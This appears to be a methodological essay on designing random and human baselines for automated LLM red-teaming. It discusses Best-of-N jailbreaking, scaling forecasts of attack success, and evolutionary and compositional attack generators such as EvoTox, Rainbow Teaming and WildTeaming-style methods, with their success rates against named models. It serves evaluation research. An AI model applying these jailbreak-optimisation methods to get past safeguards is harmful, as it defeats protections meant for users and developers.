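Resending the same words relies entirely on the target's randomness. A slightly more complex baseline also changes the request at random each time. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) applies random changes to a request's characters that leave it readable, sends the result, and repeats until a judge records a success or N attempts are used up. The paper presents this method as an attack, but it also serves as a random baseline because it doesn't use how close earlier attempts came to succeeding to choose later changes.

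"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested its attack, which tries random variants of a request, on 159 harmful requests with up to 10,000 attempts each at temperature 1. One plain attempt succeeded on 0.6 percent of the requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none with Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 10,000 random variants, the rates were 78 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Hughes and colleagues also sent the plain request 500 times, which separates the effect of random changes from the effect of repetition. After 500 attempts, requests with random changes had a success rate of 24 to 68 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was 3.5 to 22 times the rate for the plain request, which puts plain repetition at roughly 3 to 19 percent. Plain repetition had nearly matched the best published attack on Llama 2, but it was a weak baseline on these stronger models.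 A tester who used it as the only baseline could credit a guided search with gains that random changes would also have produced. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise name Best-of-N, the method with random changes, as the stronger of the two baselines.

Fresh variants help because wordings differ in how often they work. Suppose half of all variants of a request succeed 20 percent of the time and the other half never do. Ten attempts with a new variant each time succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Ten attempts with one randomly chosen variant succeed only 45 percent of the time, because half the time the chosen variant never works. In general, with a fixed number of replies, new variants do at least as well on average as repeats of old ones. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), which varied both the number of variants and the number of replies per variant on small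 open models, reports that several replies per variant can still save computation. Under the same arithmetic, that requires that repeating a variant takes less computation than trying a new one.

Best-of-N successes are also partly due to luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful text variants again, 100 times each at temperature 1, the variants worked only about 30 percent of the time on average. A tester who wants reliable attacks needs a measure other than best-of-N.

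### Forecasting a larger number of attempts

Running 10,000 attempts per goal is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues fit the curve

−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for one target and one set of goals. Their rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, were 41 percent at N = 100 and 78 percent at N = 10,000. A curve of this form through the two points has b of about 0.28 and passes through 62 percent at N = 1,000. For text requests, forecasts from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 missed by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the targets that ended up with high rates.

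On any single goal, the chance that all K attempts fail falls exponentially, as (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines how the average of this chance over many goals can still follow a power law. Attempts succeed early on the easy goals, so the goals that remain are increasingly hard and the average falls more and more slowly.

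Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They assume that the goals' probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The share of goals not yet achieved then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), and a small α means many goals with p close to zero. From a measured rate at n attempts, the forecast for N is

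ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n))·(n/N)^α

If 40 percent of goals succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70 percent. In tests, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 had an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a naive method. The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random surface changes did worse than a trained attack model with one attempt but better with 15.

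Researchers disagree about how far the curve extends. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a power law for weak attacks and a faster, exponential approach to 100 percent for strong ones. Biroli disputes both results, arguing that the exponent drifts as N grows and that the exponential stretch could come from testing a limited number of goals. Once the hardest goal in a finite set is nearly the only one left, the average behaves like a single goal. Biroli's own evidence comes mostly from adding noise to a model's internal representation of the request rather than to its text. For a baseline, a forecast over one factor of ten seems defensible if the tester labels it as a forecast. A longer forecast depends on goals so hard that no attempt in the data achieved them.

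### Newer models

Developers now publish success rates at several numbers of attempts, mostly for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5 from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat takes figures for its successor, Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's system card, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes some for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below applies the formula, assuming that every goal has the reported one-attempt success rate.

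| Target | One attempt | K | Reported within K | If all goals had the same p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |

Every reported rate is lower than the value in the last column, and the gap is large at high K. This pattern would appear if some goals were harder than others, or if the attempts resembled each other. The same system card reports no successes in 200 attempts when Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment, so the curve can also depend on where the model is deployed.

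None of these attacks repeats a plain request. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes a test closer to random surface changes, which used fixed ways of disguising the text of a request. Out of roughly 50,000 attempts against each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 (0.17 percent) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04 percent). Attacks that adapt to earlier replies had much higher success rates, although one adaptive attempt can involve many queries.

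Random surface changes may therefore be less competitive with guided search than they were in 2024, but the success rate per attempt is not enough to establish this. If each attempt had a 0.04 percent chance of success on every goal, 10,000 attempts per goal would succeed at least once on 98 percent of goals. But if all 17 successes came from two or three goals, attempts on nearly all the others might never succeed.

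### Setting up the arm

The baseline should run at the same temperature as the attack, and at the deployed system's own setting if users cannot change it. If testers can choose the temperature, they may use a separate set of goals to find the one at which the baseline succeeds most often. The highest temperature is not always best. In Larsen's experiment, the four models complied least often at 1.0, the highest temperature tested, possibly because their replies became less coherent.

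The number of times the baseline repeats the plain request, K, should equal the number of replies that the attack drew from the target, including those it used only to guide its search. One of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested drew up to 25 replies per request and submitted five for final judging, so its baseline needs 25 attempts. Target replies are only one measure of effort, but they are the natural starting point here. The tester should report the success rate at every number of attempts up to K, since the attack can lead at some numbers and the baseline at others. A small K also leaves much unknown about a single goal. If 50 attempts all miss, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 6 percent, because 50 misses in a row would happen about one time in 20 at that rate.

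Each attempt should start in a new conversation with the same system prompt and no stored memory. If the target's earlier refusals remain in its context, the attempts are no longer independent and the formula does not apply. The tester must also change the random seed between attempts and turn off any cache that returns saved replies to repeated requests, because a fixed seed or a cache can produce the same reply 50 times, which amounts to a single attempt.

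**Stopping rule.** Stopping at the first success saves money and leaves the best-of-K rate unchanged, unless the judge was wrong and the run ended too soon. It does make p harder to estimate. If the first success comes on attempt T, the obvious estimate is 1/T, but lucky early successes inflate its average. For a goal with p = 1 percent, 1/T averages 4.7 percent. Hughes and colleagues built their curves by reshuffling records that end at the first success, so the rates at small N are probably too high. A tester who wants the whole curve should make all n attempts regardless and count the successes, c. The chance that K attempts drawn from this record include a success is

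1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of n. Two wrong answers in 100 replies give an estimate of 75 percent for K = 50.

At temperature 0, a model always picks its highest-scoring next word, so a plain request should either always work or never work, and repeating it should gain nothing. In practice, replies still vary somewhat, because hardware rounding can change which word scores highest when the scores are close. Larsen found that 5 to 12 percent of requests got different verdicts across seeds at temperature 0, although some of those differences came from the judge. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also found failures in about 5 percent of replies at temperature 0. Still, Hughes and colleagues gained very little by repeating plain requests 500 times at that setting. The tester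 can check how much a target varies by sending it a few plain requests 20 times each. If the replies barely change, repeating a plain request amounts to sending it once, and random surface changes become the appropriate baseline. The success rate of these changes drops surprisingly little at temperature 0. On text requests, the drop from temperature 1 ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

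A target may block repeated queries. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) describes a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an assistant built on Opus 4.6. All failed, and the volume of mail led Google to suspend an account. If such a block is part of the system under test, both the repeated plain request and the guided search should face it, and the tester should report how many attempts each made before it took effect. To measure how well the model itself refuses, the tester can ask the operator to exempt both. Identical messages are easier to detect than varied ones, so a block may stop the plain request long before it stops the search. The search then has a real advantage against the deployed system, but part of that advantage comes from sending varied messages, and a baseline that changes the request at random would share that part.

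## How to build a random baseline

A tester can attack a target without guidance by changing the request at random, picking old questions from a data set, having a language model write new ones, or running nearly the whole search while ignoring its scores. These options leave out different parts of the method under test, so a search can far outperform one random baseline and only match another.

### Two meanings of "random search"

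Papers often call this baseline "random search", but the name covers two procedures. In the unguided version, the tester picks every candidate at random and uses the scores only to count successes. *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind, which drops the evolutionary mechanism but keeps the full method's evaluation function and number of evaluations.

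In the guided version, the program makes a random change to its current candidate and keeps the change only if the fitness score goes up. This is a simple form of evolutionary search, with one parent and one offspring at a time. Like Gay's KEYS2, it is a good baseline to compare with a more complex method, but the comparison can't show how much using fitness helps, because both methods use it.

The two versions can perform very differently. The museum's problem has 1,000 possible wordings, and trying them in random order takes about 500 queries on average. If the score rises with every correct part, changing one part at random and keeping the changes that raise the score takes about 50 queries.

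A paper's random baseline is unguided if the program would have sent the same candidates even if every score during the run had been zero. The only allowed difference is that the actual run may have stopped early after a success.

### Five unguided arms

Five unguided arms cover most comparisons. They share one loop and differ only in where the next candidate comes from:

```
for each goal:
    repeat until the budget runs out:
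        candidate = next_candidate()
        reply     = target(candidate)
        log(candidate, reply)
judge all logged replies in the same way

next_candidate() in each arm:
    data set draws       pick(seed questions)
    fresh generation     generator(instructions, original seed)
    random combination   generator(instructions, pick(ingredients))
    random parents       generator(instructions, pick(earlier candidates))
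    shuffled scores      generator(instructions, select(earlier candidates, shuffled scores))

    full search          generator(instructions, select(earlier candidates, real scores))

pick   = a draw in which every option has the same chance
select = the search's own rule for choosing parents
```

| Arm | What it shares with the full search, besides target, judge and budget | What the full search's lead over it measures |
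|---|---|---|
| Data set draws | seed questions | everything the program adds |
| Fresh generation | seeds, generator, instructions | building on earlier candidates and choosing them by score |
| Random combination | generator, instructions, pool of ingredients | choosing ingredients by score |
| Random parents | seeds, generator, instructions, repeated variation | choosing parents by score |
| Shuffled scores | all of the code, including the selection rule | whether the scores carry useful information |

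**Random draws from a data set** take almost no effort and show how easily the target fails on existing questions. They are a weak baseline for a search method that writes its own questions.

**Fresh generation** uses the same model, temperature and instructions as the search, except that the tester deletes any wording that refers to earlier attempts. Gideoni and colleagues' independent sampling is an example. A generator that can only rewrite an existing candidate should get the original seed every time. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) includes such a baseline, which always starts from the initial program and gives the model no feedback.

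**Random combination** is a baseline for methods that assemble attacks from stored pieces, such as a list of requests and a list of styles. It draws pieces at random from the same lists, regardless of which ones have worked.

A **random-parent baseline** lets changes build up over many rounds but gives every earlier candidate the same chance of becoming the next parent. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes this rule as an exploration baseline that does not depend on fitness. The paper's search mixes the rule with a fitness-based one, but a random baseline must use it for every draw. The parent pool must also include candidates the search would have discarded. For example, a uniform draw from a MAP-Elites archive is still guided, because fitness determined which candidates stayed in the archive.

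Suppose the museum runs three of these arms alongside the full search, again with invented results. Questions from old visitor surveys expose 44 wrong facts, fresh generation 55, random parents 58 and the full search 60. Of the 16 extra wrong facts that the full search exposes compared with the survey questions, the generator accounts for 11, repeated variation for three and the score for two.

Random parents can do worse than fresh generation, because a model that rewrites its own rewritings may drift off the topic of the clock tower. If random parents exposed only 48 wrong facts, fresh generation 55 and the score-guided search 60, the score would add 12 facts inside the loop by discarding bad rewrites, but the whole search would expose only five more than fresh generation. A claim about the method as a whole should therefore use its lead over the best unguided arm.

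### When building on earlier candidates helps

Findings from outside red-teaming conflict on how much repeated variation adds to fresh generation. In *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, Li (2026) had a language model look for the equation behind a set of data. Each method got 100 model calls on each of 75 cases (25 problems with three random seeds). The median error on data outside the fitting range was 0.049 for fresh proposals and 0.045 for proposals built on selected earlier ones ("parents"). These two methods each solved 16 cases. A third method, which gave the model several strong parents and told it to combine their best components, did worse, with an error of 0.200 and 11 cases solved. The quality of the first batch of proposals almost completely predicted whether a run would succeed.

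Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, found nearly the opposite for programs and prompts. They compared always revising the original version with revising the best version so far. Revising the best version raised accuracy by 0.238 on average across seven tasks. The advantage was still 0.157 when that method was given only four failed examples per round and the other was given a summary of all failures.

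The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Most of Yang and Shi's tasks hid rules or labels that the model could learn only from feedback, and one required it to discover 12 exact category names. Learning four of the names in one revision helps little if the next revision starts over. Yang and Shi acknowledge that this design favors methods that accumulate rules. In Li's experiment, a single call could produce a whole equation. An attack generator might resemble either case, depending on whether causing a failure takes several separate changes or one well-written question, so a tester should run both arms.

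Yang and Shi's 0.238 also combines the effects of reusing an earlier version and selecting the best one, because the parent was always the best version so far and no arm used random parents. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolved programs for controlling a mobile network, also had no random-parents arm. With 64 proposals per run and the same model, task prompt and evaluator, fresh prompting gained little after the first draws, while the evolutionary versions kept improving. This is good evidence for the loop as a whole, but it doesn't show that the loop needs to select parents by fitness.

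*Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) isolates the selection rule by drawing parents uniformly at random, instead of by fitness, from the same archive of earlier candidates. On one target, the search solved the problem in all five runs with fitness and in one of five without it. If the rule made no difference, six successes would split this unevenly about 5 percent of the time. Across 15 runs with uniform draws, 542 candidates that had been passed over when they were new later became parents, which never happened under fitness. Fitness may help partly by keeping the search from returning to these older candidates.

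Selecting by a score can also work worse than selecting at random. *EvoOtter* (2026) evolves software tests that reproduce reported bugs. When the program also combined pairs of tests, picking the parents at random slightly outperformed having a language model pick them. The best rule overall used a mechanical score, the share of deliberately planted faults that a test catches. Many attack generators also let a language model choose what to keep, and their developers would not notice if it chose badly unless they also ran a version that picks parents at random.

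Passing such a test doesn't prove that a method is worth its complexity, because a component can improve a complicated method that is still no better than a simple one. *ShinkaEvolve* reports that choosing parents by fitness and number of offspring beat both random search and hill climbing, but Gideoni and colleagues found that much simpler methods were competitive with the complete system.

### Shuffling the scores

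Choosing parents at random removes the influence of the score, but it also changes how the search spreads its effort. A real search might write 30 variations of one promising question, while uniform draws would spread those 30 over many questions. Concentrating on one parent can help or hurt the results whether or not that parent was a good choice. The shuffled arm keeps this concentration and removes only the information the scores give about which parents are promising.

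After each batch, the program computes the real scores and shuffles them among the candidates in that batch. Each candidate keeps its shuffled score for the rest of the run, and the search uses the shuffled scores wherever it would have used the real ones, including in the generator's instructions. The program uses the real verdicts only to count successes and to decide when to stop. In the museum's first batch, the long-winded question would have a one in four chance of keeping its score of 0.5. Otherwise, the search would spend the next round varying a question that showed no promise.

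If the full search and the shuffled arm perform equally well, the tester should look at the scores before blaming the search. When nearly every candidate scores 0, shuffling changes almost nothing, and the problem is a judge that can't register near misses. Rules with fixed score thresholds also need care because candidates in the shuffled arm may not improve. A rule that takes effect at a score of 0.35 could therefore apply much less often there than in the real search.

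Other fields use baselines similar to this arm. *Selecting for Selection* (2021) has a baseline called Random Drift, in which every candidate's fitness is a random number. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, including the tournaments that choose parents. Tournaments use only the order of the scores, so random numbers have nearly the same effect as shuffled scores when ties are rare. The two would differ if parents were picked in proportion to their scores. *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) uses the simpler version and picks robot controllers at random, regardless of fitness.

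A 1993 experiment shows why such controls matter. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* evolved rules for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update according to their neighbors. The evolved rules clustered around the middle value of a parameter called λ, which looked like a result of selection. The researchers then reran the algorithm, choosing each generation's survivors at random instead of by fitness. Mutation and crossover still pushed the population to the middle, though more slowly.

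Attack generators could drift in a similar way. A language model that keeps rewriting questions may make them longer each time, and longer questions may confuse the chatbot more often. Later questions would then get more wrong answers than earlier ones even if the score had no effect. A rising success rate during a run is therefore weak evidence that selection works.

Some generators receive feedback as text, which a tester can also scramble. The results are mixed. In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024), a model revised prompts after reading examples of the prompts' mistakes. Invented mistakes worked about as well as real ones on three tasks and slightly worse on a fourth. But *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024) found that a lie detector's performance dropped significantly when each revision used feedback written for a different example. That experiment involved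 a round of revision rather than a search.

### What EvoTox's random arm leaves out

*How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale et al., 2025) reports one of the largest leads over random search in red-teaming, but its random baseline is the weakest of the five kinds. Its tool, EvoTox, starts with a question from HarmfulQA, a set of about 1,900 questions on harmful subjects. A generator model rephrases the question five times, each time with an instruction to provoke a particular kind of toxic reply, such as an insulting one. Google's Perspective classifier scores the target model's reply to each rephrasing from 0 to 1 in six categories of toxicity, and the highest of the six scores is the rephrasing's fitness. The best rephrasing becomes the next parent if it scores at least as high as the current one. EvoTox runs for ten generations of five rephrasings, for a total of 50 tests.

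The random baseline sent 50 questions drawn uniformly from HarmfulQA. The researchers compared the most toxic reply each method found in a session and repeated the sessions 100 times. They used four target models with 7 to 671 billion parameters, paired with different generators. They included four other baselines: two sets of harmful requests, a collection of published jailbreak templates, and AutoDAN, an evolutionary attack that needs access to the target's internal probabilities.

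Every version of EvoTox beat every baseline in every pairing, with effect sizes above 0.9. This effect size means the same as the probability of improvement in Gideoni and colleagues' study, so 0.5 would mean no difference. With 100 repeats, luck is not a plausible explanation for these results.

The comparison can't show whether the search caused the difference in toxicity, because the random arm lacks not only selection but also the generator, the instructions to provoke toxicity and the repeated rephrasing. It also draws from questions that suit a different goal. Many ask for harmful information, which a model can provide politely, while Perspective measures rude or hateful language. AutoDAN's results fit this explanation, since it drew the fewest refusals of any method but its replies scored much lower on toxicity. Human raters also gave replies to the original questions an average of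 1.6 on a five-point toxicity scale, compared with 4.5 for replies to evolved questions.

In the same paper, an uncensored generator produced more toxic sessions than having the target model write its own tests, with a medium effect size. Telling the generator how toxic the last reply had been made no significant difference in any of the 11 pairings of target and generator. Neither result tests the effect of selection, because all of these versions chose parents by score.

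A random-parents arm would test whether EvoTox's way of choosing parents matters. It would keep the starting question, the generator, the five instructions and the 50 tests, but pick each new parent at random from the current parent and its five rephrasings. Its most toxic reply would count in the same way as EvoTox's. A simpler fresh-generation arm would produce ten rephrasings of the original question for each instruction. If this arm came close to EvoTox, the effect would come mainly from asking a language model to provoke toxicity.

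These arms would also make the comparison of running times more even. EvoTox took 22 to 35 percent longer on average, depending on the target, partly because picking a question from a data set requires no generator. An arm that uses the same generator would have most of the same overhead.

### Rainbow Teaming's two ablations

Samvelyan and colleagues kept the generator in both of their comparison arms, so their results say more about the search itself. The first arm, *No Stepping Stones*, ignores the archive and writes every candidate from scratch. In the trivia version it did worse on all three measures:

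| Arm | Mean fitness | Archive cells filled | Word overlap between questions (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 0.91 | 97% | 0.50 |
| No Stepping Stones | 0.79 | 90% | 0.60 |

The archive has 400 cells, some of which hold stepping stones rather than successes. If the mean covers only the filled cells, the full method ended with about 350 successful questions and the ablated one with about 275. Most of the empty cells were for short questions.

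This is a respectable lead for reusing earlier questions, but the archive also contains the original quiz questions, which the full method can build on while the ablated arm writes from scratch. An additional arm could modify a randomly chosen quiz question each time, without using anything the search has found. Any remaining gap between that arm and the full method would be due to the archive's growth during the run.

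The second arm, *Same Cell Mutations*, varies each candidate only within its own cell. The full method also outperformed this arm in the safety experiments on the Llama 2 7B chat model. Samvelyan and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks carry over between categories. However, the full method is also biased toward low-fitness cells, which may have contributed to the result. *Same Cell Mutations* lacks this bias because each mutation stays in its parent's cell. An arm that chose the destination cell uniformly at random would separate the two effects.

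Neither ablation removes the judge. Rainbow Teaming uses the judge both to guide the search and to select the final results, so an unguided version needs two archives. The first supplies parents, and a coin flip decides whether a new candidate replaces the current one in its cell. The second only records results, and there the judge keeps the best candidate in each cell as usual. With a single archive updated by coin flips, failures would replace many successes, and the full method would look much better even if the judge's guidance had not improved the search.

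The random baseline also needs the same filters as the method being tested. Rainbow Teaming discards candidates that are too similar to their parents, about 24 percent of those it writes. Removing this filter raised the success rate in the safety experiments from 92 to 99 percent but made the prompts much more alike. Leaving it out of only the random-parents arm would therefore unfairly raise that arm's success rate and reduce its variety.

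### Random combinations of known ingredients

Random combination can be a complete attack method. WildTeaming, an earlier system, randomly picks a harmful request and one or more tactics from large collections gathered online and inserts them into an instruction template, which an attacker model turns into a prompt. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) kept WildTeaming's collections of 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics and changed only how the program chooses from them.

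Their method draws 500 random combinations per attempt. A small neural network predicts how likely each is to succeed, and the program uses the one with the highest prediction. To keep exploring, the program adds random noise to the predictions, with more noise where they are less certain. It then updates the network with the judge's yes-or-no verdict. The network can learn from these verdicts because requests and tactics with similar meanings are represented by similar inputs, so a success with one raises the prediction for others like it. Choosing one of the 500 combinations at random instead would give the unguided arm.

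Both methods used the same attacker model, judge and filter for off-topic prompts, and each made 10,000 attempts per target. The researchers trained a cautious version of the network that explores more and an aggressive version that returns more often to what has worked. The table gives the number of successful attempts, with the number of different requests among them in brackets.

| Target | Random combination | Cautious network | Aggressive network |
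|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

The learned choice clearly helped, but the size of the gain depends on the measure. On Mistral 7B, the aggressive network had more than twice as many successes as random combination but succeeded on only 9 percent more distinct requests. If each request counts as a goal, the network selected its goals as well as its tactics, and it raised its success rate partly by returning to requests that the target answered easily. The cautious network gained less in total successes but covered 25 to 53 percent more distinct requests than random combination. That is stronger evidence of a benefit for a safety team that wants to find as many different failures as possible. The published totals don't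 show how much the results vary between repeated runs.

Zymet and colleagues also tested networks on targets they had not trained on. An aggressive network trained only on Llama 3 70B succeeded in 55.5 percent of attempts on Mistral 7B, compared with 56.7 percent for the network trained on Mistral itself and 25.2 percent for random combination. Nearly all of the lead over random combination was available without any feedback from Mistral, although the transferred network started fully trained. Transfer from Mistral to Llama kept a little under half of the lead. Much of what the network learned seems to be general knowledge about which ingredients work. A tester could give a random arm the same knowledge by drawing from ingredients that had worked on another model, and the search's remaining lead would show what it learned about the current target.

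A second experiment used HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The program had to use each request as given and could choose only the tactic, so it could not pick easy goals. With up to 150 attempts per request, it reached success rates of 100 percent on Mistral 7B and 93.4 percent on Llama 3 70B. The researchers compared these rates with figures for other methods from an earlier paper, but not with random combination at 150 attempts. Random combination might have done well, since it succeeded in 8.8 percent of attempts on Llama 3 70B in the main experiment. At that rate, 150 attempts on equally hard requests would almost never all fail. But HarmBench requests vary in difficulty and the experiment used a different judge, so finding out how much the network added would require running random combination on HarmBench under the same conditions.

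An earlier paper, *h4rm3l* (2024), introduced a small programming language for building attacks from reusable parts, in which each attack is a chain of text transformations. It used a similar trial-and-error learner to find chains that work. A random baseline for such a system would build chains of the same length from the same transformations and ignore how earlier chains scored.

The quality of the pool also matters. *Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026) ran the same evolutionary search six times on Llama 3 8B Instruct, changing only the pool of text fragments. When a combination scored well repeatedly, the search added it to the pool as a new fragment. A curated pool of 5,000 fragments led to 40 such additions, while a random pool of the same size led to none. The researchers conclude that the pool's contents matter more than its size, at least for this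 one model.

A random arm that used a worse pool of fragments than the search would exaggerate the search's contribution. It should draw from the curated pool as it was at the start, because the search produced the later additions. The study compared curated and random fragments under the same search, which measures the value of curation. To measure the value of the search, a tester would combine fragments from the curated pool at random. Running both pools with and without guidance would also show whether the search can make up for poor fragments or only works when someone has already chosen good ones.

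## How to build a baseline from attacks designed by people

A person who can pick good fragments for a pool can usually also attack the target directly. A manual baseline measures how many failures people find by doing so, which matters to anyone choosing between running a program and hiring a tester. But "manual" covers very different amounts of effort, so a program could easily beat one manual baseline and lose to another. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual. Some required no expertise and others used licensed professionals, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

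### Four kinds of manual arm

| Arm | Do the attackers see the target's replies? | Whom the arm represents |
|---|---|---|
| Published set | no | someone who copies known attacks |
| Expert-written set | only while practicing | a specialist who prepares in advance |
| Live experts | yes, after every attempt | a specialist who adapts to this target |
| Open competition | yes, after every attempt | a large crowd of volunteers or prize hunters |

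A published set of attacks takes almost no effort to run, and a tester can send the same attacks to every target. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that compared 18 attack methods on 33 models, includes a set of human-designed jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get around a model's refusals. EvoTox also used published templates as a baseline.

Developers can train their models to resist a public set of attacks. In *HarmBench*, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against one automated attack, which then succeeded 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent on Llama 2 7B Chat. The training helped less against attacks that work differently. Training on a list of human-written attacks could have the same effect, so a low success rate for an old set may only mean that the target was trained to resist that set.

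Stale manual attacks seem to have made CYGNET, a proprietary defense, look stronger than it was. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, note that an attack labeled "Manual" had a success rate of zero in the developers' own tests. Experienced people attacking it live achieved 70.4 percent of the same goals. Staleness explains only part of the gap, because the live attackers could hold long conversations and the two tests may have used different system prompts.

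*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. The paper tested whether the model follows its higher-priority instructions when an attacker's message conflicts with them. GPT-5-Mini did so 98 to 99 percent of the time on Gandalf Password, a fixed academic test, but only 63.8 percent of the time against people who adapted their attacks. The tasks differed, but a test that the target passes 99 percent of the time is still a weak baseline for a new attack program.

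A tester who uses a published set of attacks should also run them on an older model on which those attacks are known to work. If they fail on that model too, the tester has probably made a mistake in running them.

In the second arm, experts write attacks specifically for the target and hand them over before the test begins. The museum's quiz writer wrote 20 questions per fact this way. Perez and colleagues took their human-written questions from an earlier data set, so those questions are closer to a published set.

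Experts working live read each reply before writing the next attack, so they are the human counterpart of a guided search. Suppose the quiz writer's prepared questions expose 58 wrong facts, as before, but the same writer working live would expose 67. The guided search found 60, so whether the museum can report that its program beat an expert depends on whether the expert prepared the questions in advance or worked live.

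An open competition lets anyone submit attacks. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a public game in which players try to get a password out of a model, and it treats each player's work on one level as one attacker session. Entering the password proves that the attack worked, so the game needs no separate judge. The levels get harder, and only players who have beaten the earlier ones can attack the later ones.

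Competitions are hard to beat mainly because many people take part. If each of 100 competitors has an independent 5 percent chance of achieving a goal, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4 percent. This is a best-of-100 rate in which each attempt is one person's entire effort, which may include hundreds of messages. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested human attackers through a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and calls them "often the most effective adversaries". Even so, every competitor can fail, as happened in the email challenge against Opus 4.6.

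A program may achieve fewer goals than all the competitors combined but more than any one of them. A competition's results should therefore include the share of goals achieved by at least one competitor, by the best single competitor, and by a typical competitor.

### Rules for the human arm

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what AI developers should disclose about their tests of chemical and biological knowledge, including any human baseline. They refer readers to Wei and colleagues (2025) for guidance on running the human studies. If the people in these studies are rushed or badly motivated, the model looks more dangerous than it is, and the same mistake in red-teaming makes an attack program look better than it is.

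A report on attacks designed by people should first state how many people took part, what qualified them and how the researchers recruited them. The word "expert" is too vague on its own, because attacking a model and knowing the subject of the attack are separate skills. Most of the attackers in Li and colleagues' study had tested at least three frontier language models before release, but few had studied biology. They struggled to recover biosecurity knowledge that training was meant to remove from a model within the usual 30 minutes. The researchers then dropped the time limit, let people choose their questions and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work. The success rate was still lower than on any of the other defenses. A tester should set the criteria for an expert before the test, because calling the top scorers experts afterwards would select for luck as well as skill.

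People also differ from each other more than runs of a program do. If one quiz writer attacks all 100 facts, the result applies only to that writer. If five writers each attack 20 randomly assigned facts, the museum can at least see how much the writers differ. No writer should attack the same fact in two arms, because they would remember what worked the first time.

Learning also carries over from one target to the next. Li and colleagues surveyed their attackers, and one reported finding a reliable method for one defense only after finishing work on another. Some of the difference in results between those two defenses may therefore reflect the order in which people attacked them. Randomizing the order would fix this. Another attacker suspected that the organizers had banned a method because it worked so well, which is a good reason to write down the permitted methods before anyone starts.

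A pilot can show how long the work takes. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, three experts outside the final sample try the test first, and the organizers use their experience to set an eight-hour limit. Reports should give both the time allowed and the time people actually spent. Li and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per attempt, and successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defense. These averages leave out any attack that would have needed more than 30 minutes, so they don't show that the limit was long enough. A plot of successes over time would show whether people were still succeeding when time ran out.

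People and the program should attack the same target, with the same system prompt and the same permission to continue a conversation. They should also get the same information from the judge. The museum's program learns from its score that an attack succeeds only if the target gives a wrong year. A quiz writer who hasn't been told this might stop after getting a vague answer, thinking the attack had succeeded.

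Researchers also need to decide which tools people may use. One of Li and colleagues' attackers mentioned using another chatbot to prepare material, so even this human arm included some machine work. Banning such help shows what people can do alone, but few real attackers would accept the ban, and I am inclined to think few testers would either. A study with enough money could test people both with and without such help. At a minimum, the report should state which tools people could use.

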